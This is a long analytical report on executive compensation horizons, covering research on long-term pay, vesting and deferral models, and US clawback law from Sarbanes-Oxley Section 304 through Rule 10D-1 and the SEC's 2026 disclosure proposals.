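Research spending rose by about a tenth of its average level before profits improved. Flammer and Bansal conclude that executives took on projects that cost money at first and paid off later. The later gains fit this account, although the one for sales growth just misses significance at the 5% level. The evidence for an early cost is much weaker, since none of the small declines in the year of the vote is statistically significant.

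Companies also filed about 3% more successful patent applications in years two to four. More of their patents were heavily cited or hardly cited, and more drew on technology that was new to the company. Both patterns suggest that executives accepted riskier research. The patent data end in 2006, so they cover a smaller sample.

The social rating comes from an advisory firm, Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini. The researchers counted only strengths, such as good employee benefits, and did not subtract weaknesses. The improvement was mainly in the treatment of employees and the environment. Better relations with staff may take years to bring benefits, so a longer horizon could plausibly encourage executives to improve them, but a company can also be credited with a few more strengths by publicizing what it already does.

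### How much rests on a few close votes

Most of the 808 votes were not close, and about 55% of the proposals won less than 30% support. The estimate of 1.14% uses all the votes to fit the curves, but the narrower comparisons use far fewer.

| Distance from the threshold | Proposals | Estimated gain in share price | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 152 | 0.68% | 0.097 |
| Within 5 points | 65 | 1.42% | 0.031 |
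| Within 2.5 points | 19 | 2.28% | 0.089 |

The estimates all have the same sign and are larger for closer votes, but they are imprecise. With 65 proposals, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 2.7%. The small number of companies also means that the checks for similarity could miss a large difference. Within five points of the threshold, the data are consistent with companies on one side typically being worth more than twice as much as those on the other.

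### Whether a narrow pass changes only pay

Shareholder proposals of this kind do not bind the board, and Flammer and Bansal could not observe which boards carried them out, so they looked at CEO pay instead. After a proposal narrowly passed, long-term pay as a share of the CEO's total pay rose by 3.8 percentage points in the year of the vote and by 10.1 points in years two to four. Boards therefore seem to have responded, at least in part. The companies' annual reports also used "long-term" more often relative to "short-term", but this is weak evidence of a change in outlook because "long-term" also appears in accounting terms such as "long-term debt".

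The researchers argue that patchy implementation can only make their estimates too small. That is correct if a vote affects the company only through executive pay. But investors may also infer from a narrow pass that shareholders can outvote management and that the board may soon give way on other matters. In another test, the researchers found that long-term pay's share of total pay rose by 5.5 percentage points in the year after the vote. For a CEO with the sample's median pay of $9.4 million, that is about $500,000 a year. Moving that amount into long-term pay, along with some of his colleagues' pay, could add $160 million to the company's value, since a CEO's decisions can matter that much. It seems at least as likely that investors were also reacting to management's defeat.

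Flammer and Bansal took their method from a 2012 study by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe of votes on corporate governance. They also cite that study as evidence that takeover pressure increases a company's value. On Stein's account, takeover pressure should shorten a manager's horizon. If votes that increase short-term pressure and votes that ask for long-term pay both raise the share price, some of the gain may come from shareholders winning the vote, whatever the vote was about.

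Several checks rule out simpler problems. The effect remained without the meetings where another proposal was also close, and no jump appeared at false thresholds of 45% and 55%. CEOs were no more likely to leave after a proposal passed, so new management does not explain the later profits. But none of these checks can separate the effect of pay from the other effects of a proposal passing, because both begin at the same threshold. The increase in research spending is better evidence for an effect of pay than the share price is, although a board that has just lost a vote to long-term shareholders might approve more research without any change in pay.

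The estimate also applies only to companies whose shareholders were almost evenly divided. For votes more than ten points from the threshold, the difference in returns was a statistically insignificant 0.33%. The researchers argue that investors could predict those results, so the share price had already adjusted. This is a reasonable explanation, but the value of long-term pay at such companies remains unknown. Companies with close votes resembled others in the sample on most measures, but the whole sample consists of large companies that activist shareholders had targeted, with average assets more than seven times those of other listed companies.

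### Less waiting and more long-term pay

Ladika and Sautner found that companies invested less when vesting delays were removed, and Flammer and Bansal found that companies did more research when shareholders pushed for long-term pay. Each finding lends the other some support because the main doubts about the two studies differ. The fall in investment followed a single change in accounting rules, which can't explain the results of close votes over sixteen years. Nor can a shareholder revolt explain why that fall depended on the month in which a company's fiscal year ended.

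The two results are not exact opposites, though, because the experiments changed different things. Acceleration removed the remaining vesting period from options CEOs already held, whereas the votes increased the share of pay that came in long-term forms. Flammer and Bansal did not measure how long that pay took to vest, so restricted shares count as long-term pay whether they vest after two years or seven. The accelerating companies were also much smaller, with median assets of $499 million in the 2014 draft, compared with $22 billion in the vote study.

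Neither study estimates the best length of delay, which would require comparing similar companies with vesting periods of, say, three, five and ten years. Even if removing a three-year wait reduces investment, extending it to ten years might bring no benefit. *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) presents a model in which long vesting periods even encourage short-termism.

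## Why longer deferral can weaken incentives

In several economic models, a longer wait for pay can weaken executives' incentives. They value a distant payment less than a near one, and they may lose their jobs before they can collect it. The company can also change the rest of their contracts to offset the delay.

### What a later bonus costs

Suppose a banker discounts future money at 10% a year, and his bank moves a $100,000 bonus from year 3 to year 7. To keep its value to him, the bank must raise the payment to $100,000 × 1.1⁴, or about $146,000. If the bonus stays at $100,000, it is worth as much to him as about $68,000 in year 3. A rule that changes only the date therefore reduces the bonus's value to him and weakens the incentive it provides.

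The bank's true cost rises by less than 46%, because it keeps the money for four more years. If its shareholders discount at 5%, paying $146,000 in year 7 costs them as much as paying about $120,000 in year 3. Their cost rises by about 20%, but the banker is no better off. The delay would cost them nothing if they discounted at 10%, as he does, so the waste comes from the gap between the two discount rates.

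### How shareholders rewrite the contract

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, weigh this cost against what shareholders learn by waiting. In their model a bank manager decides once, in secret, how much effort to put into managing risk. More effort makes the bank less likely to fail at every later date. Shareholders see only whether the bank is still standing. One year of survival is weak evidence of effort, since most badly run banks also survive a year, but ten years is better evidence. Shareholders therefore pay a bonus only if the bank survives until the payout date, and they choose its size and date so that

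value of the bonus to the manager × informativeness of survival = his cost of a little more effort.

Informativeness here is the percentage by which a little more effort raises the chance of surviving to the payout date. It is higher for later payout dates, so shareholders can create the same incentive with a large early bonus or a smaller late one. In the simplest case, the risk of failure is the same every year and informativeness is proportional to the wait, so a bonus due in year 6 needs to be worth only half as much to the manager as one due in year 3.

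If the manager has no good job offers elsewhere, the cheapest payout date in this simple case is after 1/Δ years, where Δ is the gap between his discount rate and the shareholders'. That means four years if the gap is 25 percentage points and twenty years if it is five. Few companies wait twenty years, so if the model is right, either bankers are very impatient or something else, such as rival job offers, brings the date forward.

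Shareholders in the model want too little effort because the prospect of a government rescue lets a risky bank borrow cheaply. A minimum delay doesn't change this preference. Shareholders can still obtain any level of effort by adjusting the bonus and salary, but some levels now cost them more. Hoffmann and his co-authors compare this extra cost to a tax. An equal tax on careful and careless management would not affect the shareholders' choice, so the rule makes the bank safer only if it adds more to the cost of careless management.

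The effect of deferral depends on its length, as an invented example shows. Suppose the manager could earn $1 million elsewhere, so his package must be worth that much to him. Ignore his cost of effort. If the whole package is a bonus paid only if the firm survives, shareholders get careless management when the bonus depends on three years of survival and careful management when it depends on five. Each year of delay adds 10% to what the bonus costs them. If a rule imposes a longer wait than shareholders would have chosen, the firm's survival becomes stronger evidence of careful management than they need, so they shrink the bonus and make up the difference in salary, which they can pay at once.

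| Minimum delay | Extra cost of careless management | Extra cost of careful management |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $17,000 | $0 |
| 5 years | $35,000 | $0 |
| 7 years | $76,000 | $67,000 |
| 10 years | $147,000 | $186,000 |

A minimum deferral of four or five years adds to shareholders' costs only if they use the contract that leaves the manager careless. A ten-year minimum adds more to the cost of the contract that makes him careful, because that contract still needs a $500,000 bonus, compared with $300,000 for the other, and a larger bonus costs more to defer. In the full model, where shareholders can choose any level of effort, effort falls towards zero as the minimum delay grows without limit. The rule adds nothing to the cost of employing a manager on salary alone, since he has no bonus to defer.

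### Why outside offers matter

In the example, the manager's outside offer fixes the value of his pay package, so shareholders who want more effort must make that value depend on a longer period of survival. Careful management therefore always comes with later pay, and a modest minimum delay always raises the cost of careless management first.

This does not hold for a manager whose package is already worth more than his next-best job. Shareholders can get more effort from him by paying later or by paying more, and which is cheaper depends on when poor risk management shows up. In the cases Hoffmann and colleagues analyze, a minimum deferral period slightly longer than the shareholders' own choice raises effort if the manager's influence on the bank's failure rate grows over time, has no effect if that influence is steady, and reduces effort if it is strongest early on. A regulator would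 have to know which case applies to each kind of job.

The bank rules cover many kinds of job. At Barclays alone, they applied to 1,746 employees in 2020, according to the researchers' summary. A trader can often move to a hedge fund that the rules do not cover, so a moderate delay should work on him. A private banking executive is more likely to move to another bank, and if the same rule makes that bank's offers less attractive, his outside option gets worse too. The researchers conclude that a single rule will backfire for at least some employees.

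### Clawback on bonuses, and capital rules

A clawback requirement on bonuses adds nothing in this model. Shareholders who have to wait until year 4 anyway already use the extra year of information to cancel the bonus if the bank fails before then. The rule's weakness is that the manager keeps the salary whatever happens. If the rule also covered salary, the whole $1 million in the example would depend on survival. With a five-year minimum, shareholders could no longer write the careless contract.

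This finding applies to a narrow case. Hoffmann and colleagues model malus, assuming that the malus period is as long as the deferral period and that only bank failure triggers it. They leave out clawback of paid bonuses because it is hard to enforce, so their model can't show whether clawback would deter anyone. UK rules, however, allow clawback for seven to ten years, well after many bonuses have vested, and a bank can discover misconduct without coming close to failure.

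The researchers would rather see regulators start with capital requirements, which set how much of a bank's funding must come from its shareholders. Shareholders with more of their own money at risk have more reason to want careful management, and they know more than a regulator does about how to design pay that encourages it. Deferral changes the manager's contract but does not change shareholders' appetite for risk. In the model, a deferral rule can achieve the best outcome possible when the manager's effort is hidden only if the manager has good outside offers and capital requirements are already fairly high. If capital requirements are low, the regulator needs a long delay and a clawback that reaches salaries. The researchers also suggest that if banks respond to a rule by raising salaries, the minimum delay is probably too long, and they cite evidence that banks have moved pay from bonuses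 into salary.

This argument assumes that the contract reflects what shareholders want. The researchers acknowledge that a minimum delay could benefit shareholders if a weak board has let an executive arrange quick payouts for himself. Few lenders outside banking count on a rescue, so weak boards seem the more likely reason for quick payouts there.

### Looking good early to avoid dismissal

The manager in that model makes one decision, and nobody can dismiss him afterwards. Laux instead studies a new CEO whose board does not yet know whether he suits the job. The CEO divides a fixed budget between a short-term and a long-term project. If the early results are bad, the board replaces him and he forfeits all his unvested options.

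If all of an executive's options vest late, he collects only if the early results are good enough for him to keep his job and the later results are also good. Suppose he suits the job, and each period has a 20% chance of success, plus up to 40 percentage points depending on how much of the budget goes to that period's project. If he puts everything into the long-term project, his chance of collecting is 20% × 60%, or 12%. If he splits the budget evenly, his chance is 40% × 40%, or 16%. A more valuable long-term project would raise his payout but not his chance of collecting it, so he prefers the even split however much that project is worth.

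The company wants a different split. If late success is worth $1 million and early success $900,000, half of new CEOs suit the job, and replacing one costs nothing, Laux's formula puts the best share for the long-term project at 75%. The share is below 100% because the board needs some early results to judge the CEO. Laux compares this to a university department that wants groundbreaking research but still encourages a new assistant professor to finish a few small projects first.

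Laux's remedy is to let some of the CEO's options vest early but bar him from exercising them until the long-run results are known. Because he keeps the vested options if the board dismisses him, he has less to lose from a poor start, and he still gains if the long-term project succeeds under his successor. Cash severance would also reduce his loss from dismissal, but it would not give him a stake in the project's later success.

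This protection also weakens the CEO's incentive to make an effort, because a CEO who makes none will lose his job but still hold options that are valuable if his successor does well. The board therefore has to trade off effort against long-term investment, and in Laux's model the best contract leaves the CEO investing too much in the short-term project. Some myopia can remain even when the board has made no mistake and the shareholders are patient.

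How often this matters depends on how likely boards are to dismiss CEOs over early results. Laux expects long vesting periods to work as usual for established CEOs and to backfire mainly for new hires. He also predicts that companies with valuable long-term projects, such as drug makers, will let a larger part of the CEO's options vest early. Gopalan and his co-authors found that research-heavy companies have longer pay durations, which seems to conflict with this prediction, but they did not separate new CEOs from secure ones. The accelerated vesting of 2005 is also inconclusive, because it protected CEOs from forfeiture, as Laux recommends, but let them sell at once, which he advises against.

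### Forfeiture keeps executives from leaving

Forfeiture can also discourage executives from resigning, a use that Laux's model leaves out. When Angela Ahrendts announced in 2013 that she was leaving the fashion company Burberry for Apple, Burberry's share price fell 8%. She stayed for most of another year, until an £8 million share grant had vested.

The rise in CEO resignations that Jochem and colleagues found after companies accelerated vesting is much stronger evidence than one such case. In a 2015 draft of their study, acceleration let the CEO leave with $1.5 million of newly vested equity, about twice his yearly equity pay. The accounting deadlines were staggered, and resignations rose first at companies with early deadlines and a year later at those with late ones. Departures of outside directors, who held little unvested equity, did not rise. The additional CEOs who left included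 young people, recent appointees and strong performers, so ordinary retirements and dismissals are unlikely to explain the rise.

These departures were expensive. Share prices at companies that had accelerated vesting fell by 1.5%, or $32 million for the average company, around the announcement that the CEO was leaving. Companies that lost an executive raised the pay of those who stayed by 14% compared with similar companies that lost nobody, and new CEOs earned 36% more than their predecessors. Still, accelerating vesting may have been a reasonable choice. Most companies did not lose their CEO, so Jochem and his co-authors put the expected loss at about $5 million, while missing analysts' forecasts could have cost more than $20 million. Their estimates apply to companies whose decision to accelerate vesting depended on the deadline, and they don't show how many more executives would stay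 if a four-year wait became eight.

The results make one of Laux's assumptions more plausible, since CEOs care about forfeiting unvested pay. They also show that following his advice would make executives harder to retain, because one who keeps his options when he leaves has less reason to stay, even if he can't exercise them for years. A board could preserve both incentives by letting him keep the options after a dismissal but not after a resignation, provided it can tell the two apart when a CEO leaves by mutual agreement.

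### The last years in office

A CEO's incentive horizon tends to shorten as he approaches departure, even if his contract stays the same. Suppose 1,000 shares vest in equal parts over his last five years and he sells each part as soon as it vests. The fraction of his remaining shares that he is about to sell, w, is 20% in the first year, 50% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. In that last year, he gains from any spending cut that raises the share price.

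Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, found that a well-designed contract may add to this pressure. In their model, a CEO can inflate his measured performance by reducing the company's value. The best contract defers his pay, but his incentives vest at an increasing rate, and his pay becomes very sensitive to short-term performance. He therefore manipulates more in his final years. The company accepts some manipulation because it also needs him to keep working hard.

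If the same 1,000 shares vest at a rising rate, with 50, 100, 150, 300 and 400 vesting in successive years, the CEO can sell only 5% of his holding in the first year and 43% in the fourth. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from their model. The temptation is weaker than under the even schedule until the last year, but 700 shares now vest in the final two years instead of 400. A single target for pay duration would not capture this difference. The right vesting period depends on how long the CEO has left, and a rise in manipulation near the end does not by itself prove that the board chose a bad contract.

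The obvious remedy is to make part of the CEO's wealth depend on results after he leaves. Blanco-Fernández (2026), in *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics*, attributes this advice to Edmans, Gabaix, Sadzik and Sannikov (2012) and to later work by two of them. A CEO can affect those results while in office, for example by cutting a good project in his last year. If he couldn't, paying him for them would only expose him to luck. In the earlier example, the cut raises today's share price by $1 and lowers the later price by $3. If he sells all his shares when he leaves, he gains $1 a share. If he has to keep half of them until the damage shows, he gains 50 cents and loses $1.50 per share, averaged over all his shares.

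The same four economists also want pay to become more sensitive to performance as retirement approaches, partly because CEOs are impatient. Suppose a CEO discounts at 10% a year and can move a dollar of profit from next year to this year. If his stake is the same in both years, he gains from the move, because he values next year's lost dollar at only 91 cents today. His stake would have to grow by 10% a year to remove the temptation.

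Deferring pay past a CEO's departure has the drawbacks of any long delay, and it also exposes him to the risk of his successor's mistakes. He will want compensation for both. The deferral also does not help retain him if he keeps the shares whether he stays or leaves. But it directly addresses his weak long-term incentives in his last year, which a longer vesting period does not if everything vests on the day he retires.

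### A simulation that favours short horizons

Blanco-Fernández argues that extending a CEO's horizon past his tenure may reduce performance when his subordinates have short-term incentives. His evidence is an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which simulated people follow set rules. In the model, a firm makes 12 yes-or-no decisions, split among three departments. The value of each decision depends on several of the others, so a change that helps one department can hurt another. Department heads propose changes that raise their own current pay. The CEO compares two combinations of their proposals and adopts the better one if he expects it to pay him more than the present policy.

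In Blanco-Fernández's simulation, a CEO looks 1, 10 or 100 periods ahead. Each run lasts 100 periods, and each scenario was run 1,500 times. When department heads kept their posts throughout, the CEO who looked one period ahead finished with performance 7 to 10 percentage points higher than the one who looked 100 ahead, and his average performance over the whole run was 11 to 16 points higher. The far-sighted CEO turned down improvements in favour of plans that his department heads never proposed. His results improved quickly only in the last ten periods, when he had few periods left to forecast. The gap in final performance almost disappeared when the departments did not depend on one another and the CEO could choose new heads every period.

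Blanco-Fernández's simulation is weak support for a claim about pay after departure. The CEO's pay formula is the same in every scenario, and only the distance he looks ahead changes. The simulation therefore compares good short forecasts with bad long ones, rather than early and late vesting. No CEO receives anything after the last period. The firm's performance also depends on the policy in force at the time, so the CEO can't raise profit today by damaging the firm later, which is the myopia that deferral is meant to prevent. Blanco-Fernández acknowledges that the pay formulas are stylised and include no vesting schedules, and suggests calibrating the model to real data as a next step.

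The simulation raises a reasonable worry about companies that lengthen the CEO's horizon but leave everyone else on yearly bonuses. A CEO who wants a ten-year research programme depends on department heads to propose it, and they may have little reason to. But a simulation can test pay after departure only if its CEO can harm the firm in his last year and still owns shares when the harm appears.

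## United States clawback law from 2002 to Rule 10D-1

Clawback can reach an executive who has left and sold all his shares, when vesting dates no longer affect him. Since 2002, US law has required it in some cases of misreporting, but not for underinvestment. At first the requirement applied only after misconduct and only to two officers at each company. Since 2023, listed companies have had to recover excess bonuses from all their executive officers after a restatement, regardless of fault.

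### Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 304 applies when a company has to restate its accounts because misconduct led it to materially breach the reporting rules. The CEO and the chief financial officer (CFO) must then repay any bonus, incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts, plus any profit from selling the company's securities in that period (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7243*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may exempt anyone it chooses (Justia, *2018 US Code*, 2018).

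Suppose a company publishes false accounts in February and pays its CEO a $2 million bonus in March. In June, he makes $3 million selling shares. If misconduct caused the restatement, he owes the company all $5 million, even if correct accounts would have reduced his bonus only slightly. If he waits until the following March to sell, and the next year's accounts are sound, he keeps the $3 million.

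Congress did not specify in Section 304 who could sue, and the appeals courts that have considered the question have held that only the SEC can, so shareholders cannot use the section to recover the money if the SEC does not act. In a 2008 case about Digimarc, the Ninth Circuit noted that Congress had expressly let shareholders sue under a neighbouring section on insider trading but not under Section 304. The Second Circuit agreed in *Cohen v. Viray* (2010) and rejected a settlement in which a body-armour maker promised to cover whatever two former executives might owe under Section 304.

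Court records give only a rough idea of how often the SEC has acted. OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 7243* counts 35 court decisions that apply the section, the latest from June 2020, but that total includes shareholder suits and omits cases that settled before a judge ruled. According to the critical account in Mondaq's *CEOs and CFOs Beware*, every SEC action before 2009 was against an executive who had taken part in the misconduct.

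### Jenkins and Jensen

In July 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former CEO of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, to recover more than $4 million in bonuses and profits from share sales. The SEC's *Maynard L. Jenkins* (2009) describes the suit as the first based on Section 304 alone. Other senior officers had allegedly run a large accounting fraud, and CSK had restated its accounts twice, but the SEC did not accuse Jenkins of wrongdoing.

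Jenkins asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the SEC had misread the statute and that its reading was unconstitutional, as the law firm Jones Day reported in *SEC Faces Challenge to Its Attempt to "Claw back" Millions* (2009). The dispute arose because Congress required misconduct but did not specify whose. In June 2010 the federal court in Arizona let the case go ahead, though Jenkins had apparently known nothing of the irregularities when he certified the accounts. Law Journal Newsletters' *Federal Court Authorizes Clawback of Bonuses from CEO Under SOX* (2010) calls it a case of first impression, meaning that no earlier court had decided the point. Jenkins settled in November 2011 and agreed to return $2.8 million, according to *SEC Obtains $2.8 Million Faultless Clawback from CEO Under Sarbanes-Oxley Section 304*, by the law firm Cooley. That was less than 70% of what the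 SEC had sought. Because he settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The Ninth Circuit took up the same issue in *SEC v. Jensen*. The SEC alleged that Basin Water had counted revenue from conditional or unfinished sales, and it sought to recover incentive pay from the former CEO, Peter Jensen, and the former CFO, Thomas Tekulve. The trial judge held that Section 304 applied only to officers who had failed to certify the accounts or had taken part in the misconduct, as the law firm Parker Poe explains in *Ninth Circuit Holds SOX Gives SEC Power* (2016). In August 2016 the Ninth Circuit overturned the judgment in the two men's favour and sent the case back for a jury trial, holding that Section 304 applies even when the misconduct behind the restatement was not the officers' own. It was the first appeals court to accept the SEC's reading, according to the law firm Davis Polk in *Ninth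 Circuit Issues SOX Opinion*.

The Ninth Circuit did not define misconduct, as the law firm Pillsbury points out in *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose "Misconduct" Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement*. A CFO's invented sales plainly count, but it is less clear whether an accountant's careless mistake does. Under Section 304, the executive who repays need not be at fault, but the SEC still has to show that somebody committed misconduct.

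### From Dodd-Frank to Rule 10D-1

In Section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, Congress removed the misconduct requirement for clawbacks and directed the SEC to make stock exchanges require a clawback policy from every company they list. The SEC proposed a rule in 2015 and reopened it for comment in 2021. On 26 October 2022 it adopted Rule 10D-1 by three votes to two, in the release *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*. The two dissenters, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, thought the rule too broad and too prescriptive, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks*.

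The exchanges' standards took effect on 2 October 2023, and companies had until 1 December to adopt a policy. A company that fails to adopt or follow one can lose its listing. The rule covers nearly all listed companies, including small and foreign ones, as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Understanding the SEC's Final Clawback Rules*.

| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who repays | CEO and CFO | Current and former executive officers |
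| Misconduct | Necessary, but need not be theirs | Irrelevant |
| What they repay | All bonuses, incentive pay and equity pay, plus profits from share sales | Only the excess part of pay based on financial measures |
| Period | 12 months after the faulty accounts first appeared | Three fiscal years before the company had to restate |
| Who must act | The SEC | The company |

Executive officers include the president, the heads of finance and accounting, the heads of major business units and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Someone who has left the company must still repay if they were an executive officer at any time during the period over which the company measured their performance.

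The three years run back from the date on which the company concluded, or should have concluded, that it had to restate. Suppose a company with calendar fiscal years finds in March 2027 that its accounts have been wrong since 2023. It must recover excess bonuses for 2024, 2025 and 2026, but executives keep the excess for 2023. A bonus belongs to the year whose results it rewards, even if the company pays it later. If the company has deferred part of the bonus, it can cancel that part by malus instead of asking for money back.

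### "Big R" and "little r" restatements

Both main kinds of accounting restatement trigger the rule. A "Big R" restatement corrects an error that was material to the earlier accounts, meaning large enough to matter to investors. The company reissues those accounts and warns investors not to rely on the old ones. A "little r" restatement corrects an error that was immaterial to the earlier accounts but would materially misstate the current ones if the company ignored it or corrected it all at once. The company revises the old figures in its next report.

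Small errors can add up until a company has to make a little r restatement. Suppose a company with a yearly profit of $100 million overlooks $2 million of costs every year for five years. An error of 2% may not matter in any one year, but charging the whole $10 million to the fifth year would cut that year's profit by about a tenth, which probably would matter. The company therefore has to correct each year's accounts.

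The SEC's staff estimated in 2022 that little r restatements were about three times as common as Big R ones, according to Mondaq. If so, including them roughly quadruples the number of restatements that trigger the rule. It also makes it harder for a company to avoid the rule by arguing that each year's error was small. But if an error is immaterial to both the old accounts and the current ones, the company can correct it in the current year's figures without triggering the rule. Executives who might have to repay a bonus now have a personal reason to want an error classified this way, and the company and its auditors have to judge whether that classification is right.

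### How much the executive repays

Suppose a CEO's bonus is 2% of profit. The company reports a profit of $100 million and pays him $2 million, but later discovers that the true profit was $70 million, which would have given him $1.4 million. He owes the $600,000 difference, whether he invented sales or a clerk accidentally entered an invoice twice.

The company has to recover the pre-tax amount. If the CEO paid 40% tax on the extra $600,000, he took home only $360,000 of it but still owes $600,000. He may get some tax relief for the repayment, but the company can't reduce its claim while he waits for that relief.

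Some restatements lead to no repayment. If the CEO's bonus had reached its maximum at a profit of $60 million, the correction to $70 million would not have changed it. The company also recovers nothing if the error understated profit or didn't affect the measure his bonus depended on.

The rule also covers pay that depends on the share price or on total shareholder return (the change in the share price plus dividends). The company can't recalculate this pay exactly, because nobody knows what the shares would have traded at if the accounts had been right, so it must make a reasonable estimate and document it. When a whole award depends on one price target, a small change in this debatable estimate can decide whether the executive keeps it. Suppose 20,000 shares vest only if the price averages at least $50 over a quarter, and it averages $52. The executive must give back the value of all 20,000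 shares if the company estimates that correct accounts would have lowered the average to $48, but keeps them all if the estimate is $50.50.

A company may give up on recovery in only three situations. The first is if outside lawyers and advisers would cost more than the sum at stake, though the company must first make a reasonable attempt to recover the money. The second is if recovery would break a home-country law already in force when the SEC published the rule, and the third is if it would probably cause an employee pension plan to lose its tax status. The company's independent directors must decide, and they can't excuse an executive because he was blameless or has spent the money.

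Rule 10D-1 also bars companies from indemnifying executives against a clawback or paying for insurance against one. Otherwise shareholders would fund the repayment themselves. Executives may still buy such insurance with their own money, if an insurer will sell it.

### Whether blameless executives should repay

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, has defended no-fault recovery by arguing that the executive was never entitled to the money. In *Excess-Pay Clawbacks* (2011), he and Nitzan Shilon use "excess pay" to mean whatever an executive receives only because the figures were wrong. An executive who returns it still has what his contract would have given him under correct accounts, so his innocence is no reason to let him keep it. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it adopted the rule, also argued that executives had no right to this pay.

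Fried and Shilon also doubted that boards would recover excess pay if they had a choice. They found that few large US companies then required directors to reclaim it without a finding of misconduct. Directors work closely with the executives they would have to pursue, and shareholders may never learn that the directors chose not to act. A mandatory rule removes that choice and spares directors a long investigation into who knew what.

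Lawyers on the other side objected that it was unfair to make one person pay for what others did. Mondaq's *SEC v. Jenkins* describes the ruling as amounting to "vicarious strict liability". This is a serious objection to Section 304, under which a blameless CEO can lose a whole year's incentive pay, including the part he would have earned under correct accounts. It is much weaker against Rule 10D-1, which lets the CEO in the example keep his $1.4 million.

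The better objections to Rule 10D-1 concern its side effects. The rule makes a company recover the excess when an honest mistake made an executive's bonus too large, but doesn't make it pay the shortfall when a mistake made the bonus too small. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the rule lowers executives' expected pay and makes it less predictable, so they may ask for higher salaries. Executives may also resist restating the accounts, although the SEC can punish a company that hides a material error.

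No-fault recovery is also a fairly weak deterrent to deliberate misreporting. Suppose the CEO inflates profit to gain the extra $600,000, and the company has a 30% chance of discovering it and restating within three years. His expected repayment is only $180,000. Unless detection is certain, he still expects to gain, because at worst the rule leaves him with the bonus he should have had.

Section 304 recovers more money but may deter less. If the SEC sued after one such restatement in ten, the CEO would face a 3% chance of losing the full $2.0 million, for an expected loss of $60,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a smaller clawback that companies must carry out could deter more than a larger one that depends on an SEC lawsuit. Neither sum comes close to $600,000, so deterrence still depends heavily on dismissal, fines and prison.

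The rule is therefore easier to justify as a way to recover overpayments than as a deterrent. It may still make the accounts more accurate by giving honest business-unit heads a reason to ask about figures that look too good, if their bonuses depend on the whole company's profit.

### Salary and time-vested shares

Rule 10D-1 does not cover salary, shares that vest only because the executive stays with the company, or bonuses for non-financial goals, such as opening a certain number of stores. Excluding time-vested shares leaves a large gap because false accounts can raise their value too.

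Suppose the CEO in the example also has 100,000 shares that vest after three years of service. The inflated profit lifts the price from $40 to $50, and he sells them all. Rule 10D-1 requires him to repay $600,000 of his bonus but none of the extra $1 million he gained from the sale. He might have to give up the proceeds under Section 304, but only if misconduct caused the restatement, he sold within the 12 months and the SEC decided to sue. If he were the head of a division instead of the CEO, Section 304 wouldn't apply to him. Fried and Shilon wanted the law to cover gains from selling shares at inflated prices as well.

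This gap also gives executives a reason to ask for time-vested shares instead of profit-based bonuses. That change could lengthen their incentive horizons, but only until they can sell the shares.

### What companies have recovered since 2023

There is still little public evidence of how much money companies have recovered under the rule. The rule has also had little time to work, because it applies only to pay received from 2 October 2023. At a company with calendar fiscal years, a restatement in 2024 could reach annual bonuses only for 2023, and the rule did not cover all three years of the look-back until 2026.

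The cover of a US company's annual report has two check boxes that let investors follow the rule's use. A company ticks the first if the accounts inside correct an error in earlier ones. It ticks the second if the correction was a restatement that required a recovery analysis, a calculation of whether any executive had received too much. It must then disclose how much it is reclaiming, or explain why it is reclaiming nothing.

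A company that ticks the second box may have recovered no money, because many analyses may end in zero for the reasons given above. A small total repaid would not prove that the rule had failed. Executives might be taking more care over the accounts, or companies might be classifying more errors as too small to count. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare the errors themselves before and after 2023, as well as the repayments.

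### The SEC's two proposals of 2026

The SEC proposed two sets of changes in 2026 that would reduce what companies tell investors about executive pay but would not change their duty to recover it. Several panelists at the agency's June 2025 roundtable on pay disclosure had complained about the mandatory clawback requirements, the law firm Goodwin reports in *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). Uyeda, one of the two commissioners who had voted against the clawback rule, suggested that its scope and effects may have "increased uncertainty", Grogan-Fenn reports in *Relaxing Rules* (2025).

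The first proposal, Release 33-11419 of 19 May 2026, would extend lighter disclosure rules to many more companies, generally keeping the full requirements only for those with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands. Those larger companies make up 19.2% of companies but 93.5% of the market by value, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Sea Change in Compensation Disclosure Rules* (2026). The other roughly 81% would no longer have to publish a detailed discussion of executive pay or hold advisory shareholder votes on it. They would still have to recover excess bonuses, since Rule 10D-1 already applies to small companies.

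The second proposal, Release 33-11455, followed on 13 November and deals with clawback disclosure directly. It would remove both check boxes, and companies would no longer have to explain why a restatement led to no recovery. They would still disclose the total they had found impracticable to recover, but not the amount for each executive. *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes these changes. Companies would also stop tagging their clawback disclosures in a machine-readable format, according to *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

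In its press release, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (Newsfile, 2026), the SEC argues that these requirements burden companies without giving investors material information. It adds that the proposal would not change how clawbacks work. The proposal would also cut the number of executives whose pay a company must report in detail from about five to two, usually the CEO and CFO. The clawback duty would still cover all executive officers, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Less Is More?* (2026), and so would reach more executives than Section 304, which applies only to the CEO and CFO.

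The check boxes and machine-readable data are the easiest way to find out how often restatements lead to repayment across thousands of companies, although the SEC has a fair point that a check box is of little use to an investor judging a company's prospects. The SEC would be removing them just as the full three-year look-back had come into use. Researchers could still search the accounts for restatements, but if a company no longer had to explain why it recovered nothing, they would find it harder to tell whether no repayment was due or the company had been lenient.

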